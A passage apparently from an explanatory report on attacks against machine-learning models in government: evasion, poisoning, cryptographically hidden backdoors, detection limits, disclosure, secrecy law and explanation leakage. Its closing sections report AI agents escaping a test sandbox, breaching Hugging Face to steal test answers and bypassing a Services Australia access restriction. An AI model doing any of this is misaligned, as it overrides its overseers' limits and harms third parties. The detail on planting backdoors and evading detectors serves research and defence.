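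Those steps also raised the weight on shared accounts from 1.2 to 1.52 and the weight on changes of address from 0.5 to 0.66. An honest couple who share an account, have moved once and have no employer confirmation used to score 0.67 each. They now score 0.79, so the office investigates them. The office could limit this effect by retraining on its old claims at the same time, but that would tend to lower the forged claim's score again.

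Blocking only the claim that got through is no better. In the 100-input model, a claimant can bring a fraudulent claim's score from 0.6 to below 0 by moving any 61 of the inputs by 0.1, and there are about 9 × 10²⁷ ways to choose the 61. Robust training deals with many such changes at once but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Musser and colleagues add that a flaw may not last. An office that retrains its model every year may remove a weakness without noticing and introduce another. If an agency gives each regional office its own fine-tuned copy of a model, an attack or a fix that works on one copy may fail on another. The researchers expect owners to keep running models with known weaknesses more often than they would other flawed software, and to concentrate on limiting the harm.

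An intruder who takes over a web server tends to leave signs that security staff know how to look for, such as a new account or a connection to an unfamiliar address. An evasion attack leaves a claim in the database, where the office normally stores claims. Investigators can check that claim years later, but they need a reason to choose it, and Musser and colleagues point out that many security teams lack the machine-learning expertise to recognise an attack.

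### Why detection is nearly as hard as getting the answer right

An office that cannot make its model robust might hope to detect altered claims and send them to a person. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though a detector does not have to work out the right answer. If a detector works for all changes up to size ε, someone can use it to build a classifier that gives the right answer despite any change up to ε/2.

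The idea resembles a result about sending messages over a noisy line. Suppose a sender transmits 111 for yes and 000 for no. If the line corrupts one or two digits, the receiver gets a mixture such as 110 and can tell that something went wrong. If only one digit is corrupted, the receiver can also recover the message by taking the majority digit.

In Tramèr's proof, x is a genuine input and x̂ is an altered version at a distance of at most ε/2. The detector classifies x correctly, and for anything within ε of x it either gives the right answer or rejects the input. The new classifier works as follows:

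1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives an answer, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that the detector accepts, and uses the answer for x′.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range. And whatever it finds is close enough to x:

distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

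The detector accepted x′, which is within ε of x, so the answer for x′ must be right. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust within distance ε/2 gives a detector robust within distance ε.

The search in step 2 would take an impossible amount of computing for a photograph, so the construction is not a practical way to build a classifier. The title includes "nearly" because of this limitation and the factor of two. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argued that robust classifiers seemed to lack data rather than computing power. A very good detector would therefore be as surprising as a very good robust classifier.

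He used this to check published claims. On one standard set of small images, a detector that was 90% robust to changes of 8/255 of the brightness range would imply a classifier that was 90% robust to changes of 4/255. The best known classifier at the time was about 79% robust to changes of that size. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and other researchers later broke many of those detectors completely.

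The theorem applies to detectors that examine one input at a time for changes of limited size. An office can still notice that one phone number appears on 50 applications, or that someone has submitted hundreds of nearly identical claims.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

The proof mentioned earlier, that some backdoors are impossible to detect, comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. Snoogle plants a backdoor and then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves their loans. Testing the model before using it would not reveal the backdoor to the bank.

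One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. Snoogle has a secret key for producing signatures and builds the matching public check into the model. The check treats some digits of each application as a message and others as its signature, and reverses the model's decision if the signature is valid. Valid signatures are so rare that an ordinary application will practically never contain one, and nobody can produce one without the key.

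This version works with any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who can only query the altered model cannot tell it from the original. Even someone with the full code cannot find an input on which the two differ, though she may notice a signature check in it. Further training may not help either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training steps leave it unchanged.

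The other version hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that computes

sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application, and each gᵢ is a list of random numbers that the program draws before training begins. Training sets only the wᵢ. Snoogle follows the agreed procedure exactly, except that it draws the gᵢ so that each one, multiplied by a secret key k, gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn:

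cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Adding k to an application therefore reverses every cosine in the sum, and a refusal becomes an approval.

To anyone without k, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. To tell the difference, the bank would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors. Other researchers had shown that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same lattice problem. For another simple type of network, built from on-off units, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in noisy data (sparse principal component analysis), a task researchers have linked to the planted clique problem.

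Vassilev and colleagues describe these backdoors as "information-theoretically" undetectable, which is too strong, because an examiner with unlimited computing time could find them and the proofs hold only if their assumptions do. The version that stays undetectable when an examiner can inspect the weights works only for networks with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it could survive the training that most networks go through. This version also has a practical weakness, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain k.

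Even so, the result limits what anyone can certify. If a training method always produced perfectly robust models, a dishonest contractor could use the same backdoor technique to make a model that no practical test could distinguish from a robust one, but in which every input had an adversarial version. A fast program that certified all the robust models and none of the vulnerable ones would be such a test, so it cannot exist if the assumptions hold. The guarantees described earlier, from formal verification and randomised smoothing, are weaker than that. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest smoothing as a partial remedy, but a contractor who knows how much noise the bank will add can design the backdoor to work despite it.

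The bank could instead check the training. Cryptographic methods can prove that a contractor ran an agreed program on agreed data, though they take much more computing than the training itself. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers or make sure the contractor drew them honestly. It would also have to know which program to ask for, which is difficult if it hired the contractor for its expertise.

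An attacker who can only contribute poisoned data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. The attacker can plant such a rule only if training can learn it from those examples, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded or failed together.

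The defender needs examples of the trigger, and an agency that has never seen an attack has none. According to Kaneko's result, reconstruction is possible in principle after enough incidents or successful tests. The result does not help against a contractor who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly.

### Proofs in cryptography and in machine learning

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. For example, they may prove that anyone who could forge a digital signature could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work.

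Some of the known theorems about language models are to the attacker's advantage. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The theorem does not establish how long the prompt must be or how hard it is to find, so testing before release can still make attacks too difficult for most people.

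Most ordinary software has no security proof either. Formal verification has a long history in aviation and cryptography, but it costs so much that developers use it mainly where regulations require it. Comparing machine learning with cryptography therefore makes it look more unusual than comparing it with the average web server would. The server's owner can still prove something narrow and useful, such as that no name longer than 64 characters will ever reach the memory where names are stored.

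### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

Someone who finds a flaw in a web server normally tells the developer privately and waits for a patch before publishing. The flaw then gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that security teams use to check which of their programs need updating. This process works badly for a weakness with no patch, because the finder has no obvious date for publishing it and the security team has no update to install.

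It is also unclear what should count as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise whether the wearer is avoiding a camera or the sun. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model fooled by an adversarial example is working as designed, and that the fault lies with the application that let the input through. A CVE number recording only that a model is open to evasion would not help users, since every model is. NVIDIA sells AI products and has an interest in where the blame falls, but its point about usefulness is sound. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a deliberate backdoor in a particular file of weights, because users could identify that file and stop using it.

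At a meeting of the CVE Board (2025), which manages the CVE list, a working group presented draft guidance on AI products that also said most issues arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to security flaws in software it distributes, but not to ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, and generally not to flaws on its own servers. An agency that uses a chatbot over the internet could therefore search the list carefully and still learn little about the chatbot's weaknesses.

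The CVE list does include some attacks on models. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI to classify about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025. About 670 (0.52%) involved adversarial attacks, and twice as many were conventional flaws in the AI supply chain. A companion list from MITRE, which sorts flaws by type, has one type for poor handling of adversarial changes to images and sound and another for prompt injection. In November 2026, the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, linked prompt injection to 29 vulnerabilities. One of the newest was in a product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions. The entry names the product but not the language model inside it.

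Security staff also have to divide their attention between model flaws and a rapidly growing number of ordinary software flaws. Submissions to the CVE list rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). In April 2026, NIST gave up its goal of fully analysing every entry and began prioritising the most dangerous. In July, participants in a CVE Program forum (2026) reported that AI tools for finding flaws were adding to the workload at every stage.

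Many model flaws never reach a public list. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Someone who finds a flaw may also have to report it to several developers, because an attack on one language model often works on others. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that each collected different information, using between 7 and 53 fields, and that only 3 allowed anonymous reports. They built a form that can send one report to several developers and databases at once. The form makes reporting easier, but developers still have to decide what to do about a flaw they may be unable to remove.

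### Is misleading a model a crime?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they have. This fits someone who breaks into a benefits office's server, but a claimant who fools the office's fraud-detection model has used a public form as the office invited her to. Musser and colleagues concluded in 2023 that many attacks on models may involve no unauthorised access.

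The law also makes it a crime to damage a computer by knowingly sending it a "program, information, code, or command". Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so this provision might cover some attacks that the rule on access does not. It seems to cover a letter whose hidden instructions make an assistant delete case files. It would be much harder to apply to the gang that poisoned the fraud model with genuine claims, because every statement in those claims was true and the office itself chose to train on them.

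Musser and colleagues advised against creating a new offence of "AI hacking" because it could easily be too broad and most malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws. A false benefit claim, for example, is fraud whether a person or a model reads it. Existing laws are less likely to cover attacks in which nobody lies. It may be lawful to extract a model through permitted queries, as the discussion of trade secrets showed, and it may also be lawful to look for the score at which an office starts to investigate.

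Uncertainty about the law can also deter good-faith researchers, who have long worried that probing a system could lead to prosecution under the Act. A company can remove much of the risk by publishing a policy that authorises such tests, but many AI vendors have no reporting channel. Musser and colleagues suggested that the law might put pressure on vendors instead. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that advertised a model as robust when it had foreseeable weaknesses.

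### How far the contrast holds

Musser and colleagues list differences between model flaws and software flaws, but they do not regard the two as different in kind. They note that people have been evading spam filters for decades, and workshop participants saw no need for a separate system to manage AI flaws. The spam example supports part of this argument. It shows that the problem is old and that email providers manage it without a patch, by retraining their filters, using other evidence such as the sender's reputation, and accepting some mistakes. But because most spam filters are themselves learned models, the example does not show that model flaws resemble ordinary software flaws such as memory errors.

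Social engineering is a better comparison because it involves no model. A caller who persuades a clerk to reset someone else's password exploits a weakness that nobody can patch or certify as gone. If the agency trains its clerks to be more suspicious, they will also turn away more honest callers, much as the retrained fraud model flagged honest couples. Agencies therefore limit what one clerk can do and require a second person to approve risky requests. The same approach suits AI assistants, which mix instructions with data and so cannot reliably distinguish authorized instructions from an attacker's. The objection is right on this point, since security staff already know how to work with a component they cannot fully trust.

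MITRE observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. Smith and Ingram describe one such flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to other programs. One component passed text to a command that would run any code in that text. Developers of such a toolkit can apply a conventional fix by no longer running the model's output as code, without having to make the model resist every trick.

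The objection is weakest when the flaw is in the model itself. When a developer corrects a memory error, everyone who installs the patch is safe from that error, and the software probably has fewer flaws in total. Patching may not reduce attacks. Mosk found that firms with Claude Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, but attackers exploited about as many as before. Still, each patch removed a flaw that an attacker might have used. In contrast, a tester who finds 1,000 new ways to fool the 100-input fraud model shows the office that it has a problem but leaves an attacker with practically as many choices as before.

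## Do a government's duties of openness help attackers?

The benefits office can't fully repair its fraud model, so it has a reason to keep the details secret. But a public body often has to give reasons for its decisions, list its algorithms in a public register and answer freedom of information requests. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues observed in 2020 that these duties make government models harder to protect.

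Suppose the office published the three-input model's weights and its threshold of 0.7. A gang whose claims have no employer confirmation could then calculate that two claims paid into one account would each score no more than 0.67, provided each claimant has moved at most once. A third claim on the account would raise all three scores to at least 0.80, so the gang would open one account for every two claims. Without the published figures, it would have to lose some claims to find this limit.

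### Three disputes over secret methods

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns to decide which ones most need an audit. A federal statute lets it withhold how it selects returns if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. In September 2025 a federal judge let the IRS black out these scores in a tax transcript that a company had requested. According to the Department of Justice's *Grand Marina Invs. v. IRS* (2025), the IRS argued that a dishonest taxpayer who knew the technique could adjust his return to get a lower score.

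The argument for secrecy is fairly strong for taxes, because a taxpayer files one return a year and never sees the score, so he has little chance of working out the method himself. But officials can also withhold things that don't need to be secret. The Treasury's inspector for tax administration, TIGTA, reviewed 130 information requests from the 2019 fiscal year and found that staff had misused the exemption for law enforcement records in 13 of them. For example, staff were right to withhold the audit scores, but they also withheld a reason code that the exemption did not cover.

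Since 2021, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, its main benefit for people on low incomes. Staff review each flagged request. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* records that a minister refused to publish trial results, saying fraudsters could use them. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, agreed in *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024) that the department could withhold details of its Universal Credit models to protect efforts to prevent or detect crime.

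The First-tier Tribunal reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*. Hurfurt had asked for the department's data protection assessments of its profiling and AI work against fraud. The tribunal reasoned that criminals avoid areas they know to be under scrutiny, much as a thief avoids security cameras, and that they can combine details that look harmless on their own.

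The department's examples were weaker than this reasoning. It gave the tribunal press reports of two large benefit frauds, and neither suggested that the criminals had known anything about its systems. In one case, a group used fake documents to make false claims worth £53.9 million and resubmitted rejected claims until they succeeded, which took only query access and patience. But the tribunal also heard evidence in private, so the public record may understate the danger.

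The Dutch government lost a court case over SyRI, a system that could link 17 categories of records, including work, tax and housing, to pick out people for fraud investigations. The state refused to show its risk model even to the court, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. It explained only that the system gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and ignored anyone below a cut-off. The state also described SyRI as a simple decision tree that did not learn from data, but the Hague District Court (2020) had no way to check this.

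The court accepted that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify such a system, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had used SyRI only in "problem" districts. This created a risk that the system would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, and outsiders could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The court objected to the secrecy because no other safeguards made up for it, but did not order the state to publish the model.

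### What secrecy protects and what it hides

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls secrecy "not a robust solution" to manipulation, because details leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. The loan broker in an earlier example needed only seven queries to find a secret threshold. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. In the Dutch case, many of the risk factors were already known or expected, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*.

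Cryptographers usually assume that an enemy knows everything about a system except its key, which the owner can replace if someone steals it. The benefits office can change its threshold almost as easily, so it makes sense to keep the threshold secret. The office can't hide most of the inputs, because the claim form asks for them, and it doesn't need to hide inputs that are hard to fake. If claimants learn that an employer's confirmation counts heavily in their favour, honest ones will ask for it, while a fraudster still needs a forged letter or a dishonest employer.

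Secrecy also hides mistakes. An internal analysis of the DWP's model found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department later published an analysis showing that the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, although those flags were less likely to be correct. The model also flagged foreign nationals more often, but staff rejected the same proportion of flagged requests from them as from British nationals. The department has promised to retrain the model.

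Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, and that the department's other controls prevented far more fraud. These figures give a fraudster almost nothing useful, but the public needs them to judge whether the model is worth having. The department's entry in the government's register of algorithms still has redactions in 17 fields. People can challenge the refusal of a freedom of information request, but the register has no equivalent procedure for challenging redactions.

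### Gaming a rule and meeting it

People other than fraudsters also respond to published rules. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for people who will spend money or effort changing their inputs to get a better decision. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

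In the basic model, the decision-maker publishes a rule and each person then chooses how to respond. Someone with inputs x changes them to x′ if x′ gets the better decision and

cost of moving from x to x′ < value of the better decision

If several changes would work, she chooses the easiest. The decision-maker anticipates this and tries to choose a rule that still gives the right answer for people's original inputs.

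Suppose the benefits office pays £300 towards travel and tools for claimants who are likely to find work. It uses training certificates as a proxy for this and requires three. Ana and Ben have two each. Ana buys a third online for £40 without studying, which makes her no more employable. Ben spends £120 on a course and learns to drive a forklift. Ana has gamed the proxy and Ben has become more employable, but the office sees only that each has three certificates.

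The office could raise the requirement to ten. A claimant who starts with two certificates would then have to buy eight for £320, which is more than the grant is worth. A claimant who starts with three would have to buy seven for £280, and would still apply. The new rule separates the two groups perfectly, but a claimant who already deserved the grant now wastes £280 to get it. It would be better to replace the certificates with a supervised test that would cost more than £300 to fake. The office could then publish its rule and leave the pass mark where it was.

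Hardt and colleagues proved that a decision-maker can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do here. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was inaccurate.

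Keeping the rule secret can make matters worse. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error when people guess the rule − error when they know it

Suppose the office requires ten certificates but doesn't say so, and claimants believe the number is nine. Those who start with between three and eight will buy enough to reach nine, and the office will refuse them all. Being wrong by one certificate causes so many errors because people who change their inputs tend to stop exactly where they think the boundary is. In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that the extra error caused by secrecy, which they call the "price of opacity", could be large, and that secrecy did most harm to people with few social connections who could help them learn the rule. Secrecy can also reduce errors, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the rule's own mistakes.

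Openness also has an advantage when people respond as Ben did. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) shows that a decision-maker can gain from transparency if the changes people make in response improve their real outcomes. For example, publishing a rule that rewards useful training may lead more claimants to take it.

These results don't settle the dispute over fraud models, because they mostly concern people whose interests partly match the decision-maker's. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a decision-maker who makes some choices at random does better if it reveals those choices to strategic people but hides them from a pure adversary. A gang with stolen identities is much closer to a pure adversary. The DWP's witnesses told the tribunal that organised fraud worried them most, and that disclosure might even deter some individuals. An agency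 therefore has a better case for hiding the signs it uses to recognise gangs than for hiding the rules ordinary claimants have to meet.

### Explanations as a tool for attackers

An agency that explains individual decisions may reveal more information than it intends. Software can explain a decision by calculating how much each input contributed to the score, or by producing a counterfactual, a similar case that would have had a different result. For example, a letter might give a counterfactual by saying "we would not have flagged your claim if one fewer claim had used your account".

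*Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Most of the evidence concerns image and tabular data. The results below show why the attacker's access matters.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of a network that reads handwritten digits | The gradient for each query | 95% accuracy after 10 queries, compared with 1,000 using labels alone |
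| Extraction of a model trained on census records | Predictions, counterfactuals and general statistics about each input | A copy that agrees with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries |
| Membership inference on home-equity credit data | One counterfactual for each person | Finds 5.13% of members with 1% false alarms |
| Membership inference on an image classifier | Predictions and explanations, with shadow models in some versions | Finds 2.2% to 3.7% of members with 0.1% false alarms |
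| Inversion of a linear model | Another person's exact Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs | Recovers that person's inputs exactly |

Explanations most clearly help attackers with extraction. Without explanations, copying the 100-input fraud model from its scores took 101 queries. If the office returned a gradient with each score, one query would be enough, because the gradient contains all the weights, multiplied by a number that the attacker can calculate from the score. Counterfactuals reveal less, but each one gives the attacker a point close to the boundary between two decisions, so she doesn't have to search for one.

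The results for membership inference are weaker. In the earlier example of 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, the attack on credit data would correctly flag 51 people as being in the training data and wrongly flag 990. The same attack did little better than guessing in several other tests. The attack on images would flag up to 37 people correctly and 99 wrongly, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that some of its success came from a better method of querying rather than from the explanations.

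Inversion can expose information about people whose records were not used to train the model. Suppose a thief steals a claimant's letter, which says that changes of address added 0.35 to her total z but not how often she moved. If he knows from his own queries that the weight is 0.5 and that the average claimant moved 0.3 times, he can calculate that she moved 0.3 + 0.35/0.5 = 1 time. Training with differential privacy would not prevent this, because it protects the training records and he got the information from her letter. One of the studies also inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model used neither as an input, because other inputs were correlated with them.

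Withholding explanations doesn't remove the danger completely. An attacker can train an imitation of the model and generate explanations from that, though this takes more work.

### Letting some people see more than others

A court or auditor can examine a model that the public can't see. In the Hurfurt case, one of the ICO's staff visited the DWP to read the documents, and the department then released redacted versions. At the hearing, the tribunal questioned officials in private, and the department agreed to disclose more of each of the five documents. These inspections led to more disclosure while keeping secret the cyber security details that both sides wanted to protect. But the process took almost four years from the request to the decision, and Hurfurt had to argue about passages he could not read.

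Closed inspection works only if the inspector sees enough. The Hague court received neither the risk model nor any information that would have let it verify the state's account. Members of the Dutch parliament had suggested a technical audit if publication proved impossible, but the responsible minister strongly advised against their motion.

An agency can also publish its model's inputs and error rates for different groups, while showing the threshold and weights only to auditors. It could add some random investigations, which a fraudster can't avoid by studying the model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 survey, notes that random rules may be necessary for the best accuracy but can be legally problematic, since two people with identical claims may be treated differently.

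Explanations to individuals can also reveal less. According to *La información sobre la lógica aplicada en el credit scoring automatizado*, the EU's highest court has ruled that people can demand a clear account of which data a company used to score their creditworthiness automatically and how these data affected the result, and that the company cannot refuse simply by invoking trade secrecy. Such an account, free of technical detail, gives an attacker much less information than a gradient does.

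If an agency releases numerical explanations, adding noise may help, but the results vary. Oksuz and colleagues report that one set of measures cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. In another study, simple noise lowered the accuracy of stolen copies by less than one percentage point. Differentially private counterfactuals made extraction nearly as hard as it would be without counterfactuals, but they can be less useful to the person who receives them. None of these methods protects a detailed report after someone has stolen it, so the agency should store such reports as carefully as the records they describe.

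The benefits office could send a claimant a letter saying that other claims use her bank account and that the office has no confirmation from her employer, and inviting her to correct any mistake. A dishonest claimant would learn from the letter that sharing an account counts against her, but not how much sharing the office tolerates.

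## Which of these attacks have actually happened to public bodies?

The benefits office and its attackers are invented. Apart from identity fraud, there are almost no confirmed cases of anyone attacking a public body's own model. People also use "attacks on government AI" to describe conventional breaches of AI software, leaks by staff, and intrusions by AI agents into government systems, and news reports often confuse these different kinds of incident.

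### Attacks on models

Criminals have repeatedly got past the identity checks that public bodies rely on, as in the ID.me frauds, the Shanghai tax case and the gov.br break-ins. They used wigs, masks, forged licences and face-swapping apps, and there is no sign that any of them calculated a model's gradients to design an attack.

The closest look at what attackers do to a working model comes from a private company. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into giving up their passwords. The detector combines several models that analyse different aspects of a page's image, and it sends the pages it is unsure about to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST report that the team identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages. (Slides by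 Apruzzese and colleagues mention about 9,000 uncertain pages in July 2022. It is not clear why the figures differ.)

The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which are decades-old tricks, and nothing suggested that they had used an optimisation program. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists tactics including 20 cases of cropping, 13 pages with no logo, 12 with a different logo, 8 with a background pattern and 3 cases of masking. A cropped or missing logo gives the detector less to recognise, but a hurried customer may still believe that the page belongs to his bank.

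The study does not show how often attackers try to fool the detector. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the team looked closely at only a small part of the rest. Two researchers also had to infer each attacker's method from the finished page.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found 13 kinds of manipulation in real phishing pages, many of them changes to logos. Attackers also hide text in emails. *A Million Phishing Emails Are Hiding Behind Invisible Text* (2026), from Secure.com, which sells security products, reports more than a million such phishing attacks since April. An email might contain a 400-word story about a puppy, which the filter reads but the recipient cannot see. The company's count does not show how many of the emails went to government addresses.

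### What the catalogues contain

Many of the cases in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, are tests by researchers. NIST mentions successful evasion of four systems: two detectors of malicious network activity, Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email filter. All four cases were demonstrations, and none led to attacks in the wild.

Incident databases record past harm, usually after someone has reported it publicly. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. These databases also cover much more than attacks on models. Another database includes OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which counts as an AI incident because a malfunctioning AI system carried out a cyberattack. A rise in entries can therefore reflect harm caused by AI systems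 as well as attacks on them.

The table sorts the cases described so far by type of attack.

| Attack | Confirmed cases at public bodies | Cases elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with masks, deepfakes or forged documents | ID.me, the Chinese tax platform, gov.br | Banks and payment platforms |
| Evasion with calculated changes | None | Researchers' demonstrations on commercial products |
| Poisoning | None | Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal |
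| Backdoor in a model's weights | None | Researchers' demonstrations |
| Indirect prompt injection | None | EchoLeak and other demonstrations, and instructions planted on websites |
| Membership inference and training data extraction | None | Researchers' demonstrations, including on ChatGPT |
| Model extraction | None | Distillation campaigns against Anthropic and OpenAI |

The Census Bureau's reconstruction of its own 2010 data is not in the table, because the Bureau did this as a test and the target was published statistics.

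Prompt injection may be the first of the empty entries to gain a recorded case. Last Week in AI, a news digest, reports that Google searched archived copies of public websites for known injection patterns and found that malicious attempts had risen by 32% over several months. Google published the result in April 2026. A search for known patterns misses new ones, and a planted instruction does harm only if an AI agent reads and follows it. But agencies are giving AI assistants access to the web, where they could encounter these instructions.

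### Exposed software and a leak at CISA

An agency can lose data from an AI system even if nobody attacks the model. FoxxeLabs' *AI Infrastructure Exposure Crisis* describes an investigation that found more than 90 AI installations in government, marketing and finance that were open to outsiders. An intruder could have rewritten a chatbot's instructions or read its users' data. These are conventional security flaws, which the owner can fix by requiring a password. The figure does not separate government installations from the others, and an open installation does not prove that anyone got in.

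In the largest recent government breach linked to AI, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as tools to examine the systems of Mexican government agencies and develop ways to break in. The campaign exposed about 150 GB of data, including sensitive tax data. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes the breach in its summary of a report by OWASP, a software security nonprofit.

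Staff can also leak data themselves. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were not classified, but they were marked "for official use only", meaning they were sensitive and not for release. TRT World, citing Politico, reports that most employees of CISA's parent department could not use ChatGPT at the time. Gottumukkala had asked for special permission soon after he arrived in May.

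CISA's monitoring systems raised several automatic alerts in August, and senior department officials began a review of the damage. Its conclusions are not public. There was no attacker, and ChatGPT worked as designed. Even if OpenAI had trained a model on the documents, the model would probably have memorised little of them. The more immediate problem was that a private company now held copies that the department did not control.

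### Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. The company did not know whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and no direct access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied software packages to the test environment. They then took over another company's coding environment and used it as a base. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over two and a half days and concluded that they had been trying to steal the answers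 to the test.

The agents got in with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing software run their code. This wasn't poisoning, because the dataset exploited conventional flaws in the software that opened it, and no model had to train on it. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the company's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

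The break-in at Hugging Face, a private company, led OpenAI to review what its agents had been doing elsewhere on the internet. By 25 September it had notified dozens of organisations, including some public bodies. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes OpenAI's explanation that models doing research often go to authoritative sources of public information, which include government websites.

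### Agents on government websites

The most serious government case was in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal evaluation when a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, a federal agency, denied it some of the information. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) reports that the agent got around the restriction, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. How it got around the restriction is not public. In LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach*, OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The website held no individual medical records. Investigators were also checking three other Australian bodies, but had not confirmed that the agent got into their systems.

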